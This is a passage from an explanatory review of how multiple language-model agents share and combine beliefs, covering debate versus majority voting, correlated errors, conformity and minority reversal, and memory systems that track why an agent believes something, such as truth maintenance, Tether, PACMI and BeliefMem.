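Agents can also agree and still know much less than they could. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to two coin tosses. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and they must predict whether the results differ. Each has a credence of 50%, so they agree immediately, and announcing these credences changes nothing. If they told each other what they had seen, both would know the answer.

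*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes problems in which two agents immediately agree on which action seems best, but would choose far better after exchanging a few well-chosen bits. If the ideal exchange takes *c* bits, the value of the action they agree on can be as low as 2^(−*c*/2), on a scale with a maximum of 1. For ten bits, that is about 0.03.

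What agents tell each other therefore matters. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare agents that exchange probabilities with agents that exchange only their preferred actions. In one of their problems, Alice has two pieces of information and Bob has one, and they must decide between yes and no. With one set of facts, the exchange of probabilities goes as follows:

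| Speaker | Probability that "yes" is right | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | Yes |
| Bob | 55% | Yes |
| Alice | 45% | No |

Alice can infer from Bob's 55% that his information counts against "yes", and she can combine it with her second piece of information. If Bob had only answered "yes", Alice could not have known this and would have stayed at 70%. In this problem, agents that exchange only actions make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

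Probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated. Shi and colleagues gave language models different views of the same maze and had them choose moves together. The models' stated probabilities were often no more helpful than actions alone. Correcting those probabilities using past results consistently improved the models' decisions.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreements in which both sides have the same evidence. Epistemic peers are equally competent and equally well informed. For example, two instances of one model might read the same connection log and arrive at credences of 80% and 40% in D.

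Conciliationists hold that each agent should move towards the other's estimate, perhaps to 60%. One of the two agents has made a mistake, and before they compared answers, neither had reason to think the other was more likely to make one. An agent that dismisses its peer because its own reasoning supports 40% is relying on the reasoning that is in question.

Defenders of steadfastness hold that an agent with good reasons may keep its view. If the log supports a probability of 40%, it still does after another agent misreads it. An agent that always splits the difference would give up a correct answer whenever a peer made a mistake.

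The dispute is about whether an agent can treat the quality of its own reasoning as grounds for trusting itself over a peer. In practice, the two instances can often avoid the question by comparing their reasoning step by step. One may then notice that all three timeouts came from the same account. The two agents that investigated the import are not peers in this sense, because each has evidence that the other lacks.

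### Pseudo-disagreement

Konigsberg thinks that this whole debate is irrelevant to language models, because their disagreements are only pseudo-disagreements. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Disagreement is informative because it indicates that another agent has evidence one lacks.
2. It can indicate this only if the other agent has a belief based on its evidence.
3. A model's output is a sample from a probability distribution over text, not a report of a belief.
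4. So when outputs differ, this provides information about the models or about chance, but not about the world.

Someone who attributes beliefs to models will reject the third step. Smolin and Wilder used a hidden number to link strong models' stated probabilities to their decisions, and an interpretationist can cite that number as evidence of an underlying state. An output can be a random sample and still be a noisy report of that state. Konigsberg answers a similar objection by arguing that a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing anything, and that training can make what a model writes differ from what it represents. But unlike a thermometer, a strong model makes decisions, and these largely fit the probabilities it states.

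The conclusion is too strong even if models have no beliefs. A reliable thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature. In the same way, if a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An observer who started at even odds should then be 80% confident that the answer is yes. If an equally accurate model with independent errors answers "no", the observer should go back to 50%, so the second output changes what it is reasonable to believe about the world.

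Konigsberg's argument is most convincing for two runs of one model on the same prompt. Both runs have the same information, so a difference between them mainly indicates that the answer is unstable. The argument is least convincing for agents with tools. The two import agents have different observations in their contexts, so their disagreement does reveal evidence that they have not shared.

### How debate works

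In multi-agent debate, several model instances try to improve one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. The scaffold gives each agent the question again, together with the other agents' latest answers.
3. Each agent answers again, and may change its mind.
4. The second and third steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
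5. The answer that most agents give in the last round wins.

Leaving out the middle three steps gives a simple majority vote. Choi and colleagues asked how much of the benefit comes from the vote and how much from the debate.

Their theoretical model resembles drawing balls from an urn. Each agent has an urn with, say, six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so its belief in the right answer is *p* = 0.6. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. With five agents, an average of three answers will be right, so the expected share of right balls is

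(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6.

In general, suppose an urn has *a* balls and the agent sees *n* answers. If the agents it listens to have the same average belief *p* as it does, the expected number of right answers is *np*, and the new share is expected to be

(*ap* + *np*) / (*a* + *n*) = *p*.

The agents' belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale, so debate does not raise it on average. Voting improves accuracy without any debate. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right 68.3% of the time.

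In this example, one round of debate makes the majority vote slightly less accurate, because the agents have all seen the same five answers and tend to be wrong together. Averaged over all possible first rounds, the majority after debate is right 67.5% of the time.

The result depends on the strong assumption that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If one agent pointed out that all the timeouts came from one account, the others would treat this as one vote for L. The theorem shows that exchanging answers does not help when agents have no way to tell good ones from bad, but it leaves open whether good arguments would help.

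Choi and colleagues tested debate with five instances of a small model on seven sets of questions. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The agents' average accuracy also stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts. But for Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, on which voting was right 99% of the time and the best overall form of debate only 76%. Without that set, the averages are 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for the same form of debate. Voting's lead is more robust for Llama, at 69.7% compared with 67.4% for the best form of debate. Debate also did somewhat better than voting on medical questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

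When Choi and colleagues used the known answers to stop agents from abandoning correct ones, debate did much better than voting. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but the result shows that debate could help if agents were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones.

### Diverse answers and informative confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, proposed two ways to improve debate, one of which is to start from more varied answers. Their program samples ten first answers and picks five, keeping as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates with at least one correct first answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

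Variety does not change the martingale, and it can weaken the vote. If seven of the ten answers are right and the three wrong ones differ from one another, the program picks each wrong answer once, so the right answer gets only two of the five places. The agents then have to recognise which answer is right.

The other proposal is to weight answers by confidence. Suppose that in the urn example right answers are given with more confidence, so that each adds 1.5 balls on average, while a wrong answer adds 0.5. After one round, the expected share of right balls is about 67% instead of 60%. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer tends to rise whenever more confident answers are more likely to be right. Weighting gives no advantage if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and it makes the results worse if wrong answers are given with more confidence. They therefore used reinforcement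 learning to train the models to state calibrated confidence and to use other agents' confidence.

The table gives accuracy for school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model and questions | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Diverse answers only | Confidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
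| Qwen, MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Llama, MMLU | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% | 35.2% | 35.2% |

The combination beat majority voting in all 16 reported pairings of model and question set, though sometimes by only 0.2 points. Diversity alone did worse than majority voting in five of them. The variety of first answers also correlated only very weakly with how much ordinary debate helped (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

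The comparison favours the new method because it used ten first answers and extra training, whereas the vote used untrained models. Training alone does not explain the gains, because models that learned to pick the best answer without using confidence did worse in 15 of the 16 pairings. The two papers are therefore compatible. Debate can improve beliefs when agents have an informative signal of which answers to trust, but not when every answer counts equally.

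### How many independent opinions?

The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic argument for majority voting. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models violate this independence assumption because they learn from similar data in similar ways.

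A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If *n* agents' errors all correlate with one another at *r*, the average of their answers varies as much as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. Five agents whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7 independent agents.

| Agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
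|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between agents, no matter how many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

The formula measures how much the average varies by chance, so it does not cover errors that all the agents are likely to make. If every instance overlooks the request limit, adding instances makes the wrong answer look more certain. Correlation also differs between questions, so it can be high on a particular question even when the average correlation is low.

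### Conformity and minorities that are right

Debate can increase this correlation through conformity, where agents change their answers because others disagree rather than because the others have given a good reason. Following a majority can still be reasonable. When four other agents all reject an agent's answer, that is strong evidence against it if they judged independently, but much weaker evidence if they copied one another.

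In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer exam questions and then debate them for three rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. In 23.9% of these cases, they ended up unanimously accepting a wrong answer. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

Wang and colleagues blame social reinforcement for agents adopting wrong answers, but their figures do not rule out that agents may also have found the arguments for those answers plausible. Showing agents the same answers with and without the arguments could separate the two causes. Even when the models ended in unanimous agreement, as they did on 4,020 questions, 14.6% of their answers were wrong.

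A minority is sometimes right, but it is hard to tell when. He and colleagues had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. On 686 of them, the final vote was two to one, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of these cases. The researchers compared several rules for overturning the majority:

| Rule | Overturned correctly | Overturned wrongly | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
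| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Have GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Use a small program trained on past debates | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The loss from always siding with the minority may be overstated, because the count treats the majority as right whenever the lone agent was wrong, when both may sometimes have been wrong. The trained program used features such as how much support each side received, whether that side offered new arguments, and how often agents changed sides. Its measured gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each question set using the same cases they measured the gain on. With a single threshold for all sets, the best gain was 1.1 points.

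The program did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct. In a calculation, a lone agent can point to a specific mistake that others can check. This suggests that finding an error or having evidence the majority lacks is a better reason to follow a minority than its persistence or eloquence. If ten instances read the same three timeouts and an eleventh has received data from the second account, the eleventh deserves more weight than the others combined.

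### Four ways to combine opinions

A group of agents can vote, average their probabilities, pool their evidence or refer the question to a person. Each method needs something different:

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Agents that are usually right and make different mistakes | It ignores confidence and counts copied opinions as new ones |
| Averaging probabilities | Calibrated numbers for the same set of answers | It cannot make a group more confident than its most confident member |
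| Pooling evidence | Access to the original observations, their provenance and a shared list of possible explanations | It can overload the context, and agents may weigh the evidence badly |
| Escalating to a person | A good rule for when to ask, and someone who knows or can find out more | It takes people's time, and they may share the agents' mistake |

Averaging is usually the wrong way to combine independent evidence. If two agents have each seen one of two independent timeouts, each has a credence of 27% in D. Their average is still 27%, but the probability given both timeouts is 36%. Averaging makes more sense when the agents have the same evidence and differ only in how they read it.

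Wang and colleagues averaged three models' probabilities for each possible answer, then used past questions with known answers to set a threshold. The system keeps every answer above the threshold, and this set should include the right answer in at least 95% of new cases. The system acts on the answer if only one remains and asks a person if several do. The guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, and only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

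In the last round, this rule flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A person would have had to review about 1,100 right answers to catch 480 wrong ones. In law, the rule flagged nearly every answer, including 95.9% of the right ones. Simply asking a person whenever the top probability was below 95% worked about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

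The two import agents show how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose the first agent overlooked the request limit, so its three timeouts gave it a credence of 99.5% in D, while the second agent has a credence of 1.4% in D and favours L. Their vote is a tie. If the company adds two more instances that read only the first agent's log, D will probably win by three to one, although nobody has made a new observation. Averaging the two original credences gives about 50%, which neither agent's evidence supports.

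Pooling the observations is better but not enough. Learning only that the second account succeeded would leave the first agent's credence in D at 91%, as in the earlier calculation. The first agent also needs the second agent's explanation that a request limit could cause all three timeouts. With that explanation and both sets of observations, the probability of D is 4.5%. L explains why one account failed and the other succeeded. The agents can test L by sending a request from each account at the same moment, which would also show whether the service had recovered in the meantime.

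If the agents cannot run that test, they should ask a person and include the connection logs from both accounts, so the person can see that only the first account is failing. If they report only that they are split between D and L, the person is left with the same tie.

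## Agents with explicit records of belief

The two import agents could combine what they knew only because each still had its observations and reasons, neither of which was in the notes file. Truth maintenance is the oldest remedy: a program stores each belief with the reasons for it, and withdraws the belief when those reasons no longer hold.

### Nodes, justifications and relabelling

Jon Doyle described such a program in 1979. It stores every claim as a node, and every reason for a claim as a justification, which is a list of conditions on other nodes. Each node has one of two labels. IN means that the program currently has a valid reason for the claim. OUT means that it has none, so an OUT claim may still be true. In outline, the program follows these rules:

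1. It labels an observation IN when the agent records it.
2. It labels any other node IN if at least one of its justifications holds. A justification can require some nodes to be IN and others to be OUT.
3. When a label changes, it marks OUT every node that depends on the changed one, directly or through other nodes.
4. It then goes back through these nodes and marks IN each one that has a valid justification, until no label changes.

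For the import, the nodes could look like this:

| Node | Justification | Morning | After the second account's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: three requests timed out | Observed | IN | IN |
| K: the sign-in server accepted the key | Observed | IN | IN |
| S: the service answered the second account | Data arrived, and no sign of a stored copy | OUT | IN |
| D: the service is down | T is IN and S is OUT | IN | OUT |
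| C: the import must be cancelled | D is IN | IN | OUT |
| V: our credentials are valid | K is IN | IN | IN |

Withdrawing D also withdraws C but not V. A belief base can do the same, but only if the agent has listed the link between D and C. The record also lets the agent restore beliefs. If the agent learns that the data came from a stored copy, S goes OUT, and D and C become IN again.

The order of the last two rules matters. Suppose a later session reads C in the notes and records it as a further reason for D. A program that kept every node that still had a justification would keep both, because C and D would support each other. Doyle's program marks both OUT first, and they stay OUT because each needs the other to be IN before it can return.

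Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores each claim with the sets of assumptions that would each be enough to support it. Suppose one assumption is that an outage caused the timeouts, and another is that a request limit did. Either assumption supports the claim that tomorrow's import from the first account will fail, so that claim has two sets. Claim C has only one, which contains the outage assumption. An agent that rejects the outage assumption should therefore drop C but still expect the first account's import to fail. The program can keep both explanations open, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

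Both programs take the justifications as given. The reasoning programs of that time applied explicit rules, so they could record each step as they took it. A language model leaves no such record, so the scaffold has to prompt the model for one.

### Dependencies that cross sessions

The import agent's mistake spread over three sessions. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) shows that distance between sessions can cause errors even when every record was true when it was saved. In one of the paper's simulated histories, an assistant checks a software library called grouse, which passes. Grouse depends, through other components, on a signing key called onyx. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse. The assistant searches its memory and finds the record that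 grouse passed but nothing about onyx, so it publishes grouse without checking it again.

An agent with a memory of separate facts published 645 of the 657 objects for which it relied on an outdated verdict and had nothing about the failed component in its context. Better reasoning could not have prevented this, because the agent's context would have been the same if the key had still been valid.

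The proposed remedy, Tether, adds one field to each saved verdict, listing the exact versions of the components the verdict depends on. The model fills in this field when it saves the verdict, when the relation between verdict and components is usually still in its context. Before the agent next reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these links through the whole store. If any component has failed or has a newer version on record, the program presents the verdict as unsettled, which gives the agent a reason to check it again.

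The main test covered 60 simulated worlds, with the model gpt-6-luna in every role. Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory programs.

| Memory | Published although a component had failed | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with every earlier verdict unsettled after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
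| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to rely on its memory in a related test, it published 37% of the affected objects with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

Discarding every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but wasted checks. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected loss from such a reset in a small example. A plan covers a piece of software, an audit, and a release that needs both. The software is equally likely to be finished or unfinished, and the audit is equally likely to be valid or invalid. A mistake about the software or the audit carries a loss of 1/4, and a mistake about the release carries a loss of 1/2. The audit then turns out to be invalid. Leaving the plan unchanged has an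 expected loss of 1/4. Clearing the whole plan reduces this to 1/8, because half the time finished work is repeated, and correcting only the audit and the release reduces it to zero.

Tether works only as well as the model records dependencies. The agent published 9.4% of the affected objects when the user stated the relation in a session before the one with the verdict, and 22.1% when the user stated it in a later session. Almost all these errors came from missing links. The agent published 40 of the 81 objects with a missing link, but only 1 of the 370 whose links were complete. The simulated users stated every dependency outright, whereas the import agent would have had to notice for itself that D depended on the account it had used.

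An agent can instead look for broken dependencies when it returns to a task. In *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model first proposes recent changes that might affect a saved item. A separate step then verifies whether each change does, and the agent receives only the items that pass this and several other checks. On the part of STALE in which a change undermines an old memory indirectly, one Qwen model reached 52.3% accuracy with TRACE, compared with 30.0% for the best of five simpler policies. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as those policies. In a smaller comparison, CUPMEM, which looks for conflicts when it saves information, scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% but used four times as many tokens. TRACE brought no consistent gain where updates stated what they replaced.

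### Keeping withdrawn beliefs as history

The import agent cancelled the import because it believed D, so deleting D would destroy the explanation for the cancellation. To preserve such explanations, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on Tether, designed a system with four labels instead of two, described in *PACMI*. A model decides which memories the new evidence replaces, and the system labels these "superseded". It then follows stored links from them, labelling the claims they supported "needs verification" and the decisions that used those claims "historical only". Everything else stays "active", and the system deletes no text. In the import example, D would be labelled "superseded", C "needs verification" and the cancellation "historical only".

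On 300 questions about 100 short cases, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers and the best of five other methods gave 29. The entire difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact was still true. A method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

The links contributed little to this result. Without them, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the separate step that checks each question for outdated assumptions raised the errors on such questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. That step also uses the most computation in PACMI, which made 400 auxiliary model calls, compared with 100 for the best alternative. The links had little chance to help in this test, because each case had only six old memories and the model saw five entries at a time, nearly always including the new evidence. Tether's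 test is more informative about links because the failure and the verdict were far apart. Annotators supplied the dependencies in PACMI's test, so the test does not show whether a model could have found them.

### Checking the model's own receipts

A model can record a wrong dependency as well as miss a real one. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested how often this happens in a database that a Claude model built from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted. For each item, the model also wrote a receipt in de Kleer's style, which lists alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly enough to support the item on its own. When a source is retracted, a program keeps the item if at least one set contains no retracted source. Checking the whole database takes at most 21 milliseconds and needs no model calls.

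To test the receipts, Choudhary removed the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach its earlier conclusion from what was left. An item counted as alive if at least four of the five answers were yes, and dead if at most one was. In a second test, Choudhary removed every statement that used an unsound type of relation.

| Receipt | Correct after retractions | Correct after removing a relation |
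|---|---|---|
| For a decision that two names mean the same thing | 68% | 85% |
| For a whole summary | 33% | 36% |
| For each sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

Every error on whole summaries was a failure to remove text that should have been removed. The original prompt collected the dependencies of each sentence in one list, so evidence for a single sentence could keep the entire summary in place. The import agent would have had the same problem with a line such as "The credentials are valid but the service is down", because the accepted key, which supports the first half, would have kept the second half in the notes too.

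With ordinary deletion, which removes only the facts taken directly from retracted papers, 28.0% of searches still returned at least one dead item in the first ten results. Following the receipts reduced this to 0.8%, and also deleting every affected summary reduced it to 0.4%. The receipts made up about a quarter of what the model wrote while building the database and cost roughly $0.30.

Rebuilding the database without the retracted papers would also introduce unrelated changes. Two builds from identical sources differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. Choudhary's test is limited too, because a model may reproduce a conclusion it learned in training. The test therefore measures whether the model would write the item again, not whether the remaining sources support it.

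### Several explanations with probabilities

Truth maintenance would have removed D in the afternoon, but it would not have expressed how weak D was in the morning. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, use nearly the same example, an agent that sees repeated timeouts from a service, saves that the service has failed and never tries it again. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate explanations, such as a failure and a temporary request limit, each with a number between 0 and 1. When an observation supports a candidate, the number becomes

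new = 1 − (1 − old) × (1 − strength),

up to a maximum of 0.99. A model estimates the strength. If D and L both start at 0.7 and two further timeouts each support both with a strength of 0.5, both numbers rise to 0.85 and then to 0.925.

These scores add up to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of rival explanations. Liao and colleagues call them uncalibrated confidence scores. The rule also treats every timeout as independent. When an observation supports a competing explanation, the old explanation's score drops to 0.25, however strong the new evidence is. Under Bayes' rule, the drop would depend on the likelihood ratio.

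The system still performed well. On the household tasks of ALFWorld it succeeded in 59.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the best other memory and 22.4% without one. Two variants help to explain why:

| Version | ALFWorld, success | LoCoMo (long conversations), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest explanation kept | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| All explanations kept, numbers hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
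| Full BeliefMem | 59.9% | 42.4 |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from keeping the alternatives visible, and the numbers added less. In the conversations, the numbers mattered more. The version with one explanation did worse on ALFWorld than several ordinary memory programs that also store single conclusions, so comparing against it probably overstates how much such memories lose.

### Arithmetic outside the model

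Models often update by the wrong amount, so an engineer can have an ordinary program do the updating instead. The model reports what it observed and how probable that would be under each explanation, and the program multiplies the odds accordingly. The control layer, the part of the scaffold that tracks beliefs and chooses when to act or check, then follows Bayes' rule even if the model does not. The order of independent observations no longer matters, and the agent can't forget one that the program has counted. But the program needs a complete list of explanations, and it will still rank D highest if the model leaves out L.

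The *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) is a working system of roughly this kind for simulated debates. A model extracts the arguments from each message, and a scorer gives each a strength between 0 and 1. If two arguments on the same side are nearly the same, the program keeps only the stronger. It then calculates

log-odds = Σ ± ln(1 + strength × weight),

with a plus for arguments in favour and a minus for arguments against. An argument with a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.4. The researcher sets one weight for the agent's initial arguments and another for those it hears later. The program converts the result into a position between −1 and 1 and instructs the model to argue from that position.

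Anyone can trace a change of position to particular arguments, so updates are auditable in the way Li and colleagues call for. But the strengths are ratings of how good an argument is, not likelihood ratios. "Three requests timed out, so the service is down" might get a high rating although it does not favour D over L. Dropping near-duplicates would keep the agent from counting one timeout three times, but it could also merge three independent timeouts that the agent describes in the same words.

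Yang and colleagues also applied the formula to 2,495 records of people who had stated their opinions before and after an online discussion. On a scale from −1 to 1, its typical error in reconstructing the final opinion was 0.466, compared with 0.489 when assuming that nobody changed their mind. For people who moved in the direction of the arguments they had received, the error fell from 0.718 to 0.395, but these people can be identified only after seeing their final opinions. The researchers acknowledge that the agents' changes of position largely reflect the formula by design, so the experiments are not evidence about how models themselves form beliefs.

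### Better scaffolds or better models

Ríos-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in their scientific agents' success. They argue that scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning and that developers would have to train the models to reason differently. Yet Tether cut unsafe publications from 62% to 0.3% without any change to the model.

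The two results are compatible. Neither scaffold that the scientific agents used kept a separate record of hypotheses and their grounds, so the 1.5% does not measure the effect of keeping one.

The failures also differ in whether the agent had the decisive fact. Tether's agent lacked it, and training could not have put it into the agent's context. The chemistry agent had the decisive fact in its context, yet it submitted a molecule that it had proposed and then rejected. A scaffold with explicit records could have refused an answer that the agent had marked as refuted, but it could not have supplied a better one.

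Results for other models suggest that both sides are partly right. Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three more models, each writing the memory and acting on it:

| Model | Unsafe, separate facts | Unsafe, Tether |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 62% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78% | 30% |

Recording dependencies helped every model, but the remaining risk depended heavily on which model recorded them. Training a model to notice and record dependencies could therefore make the same scaffold safer.

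### What the record leaves to the model

Even a perfect relabelling program depends on the model to recognise evidence. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, and no program can follow a link from a failure that isn't in the store. The import agent might also have recorded the day without data as a new observation supporting D. Doyle's program would have accepted it, unless the model had also recorded that the cancellation caused the gap. Faults in the scaffold can also corrupt a record. During Choudhary's study, the software stored a message about a usage limit as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts, and two databases were left empty.

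A model may also fail to follow a correct record. PACMI's three remaining errors all came after it had detected the outdated assumption and put the current fact into the prompt. The scaffold can enforce the record for actions, for example by refusing to cancel an import unless C is IN, but it cannot control how a model weighs BeliefMem's numbers.

Whether the memory is worth maintaining depends mainly on how much time and other resources a fresh check takes. With Tether, an agent made about 1.5 fewer checks per request than one that checked everything, but it read about 2,400 more tokens per request, and maintaining the memory took roughly 2,600 tokens per earlier session. That tradeoff is worthwhile if each check is a slow security scan or a laboratory test. The import agent's check needed only one request from the second account, so repeating it before every cancellation would be simpler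 and safer than maintaining a record of why the last one failed.
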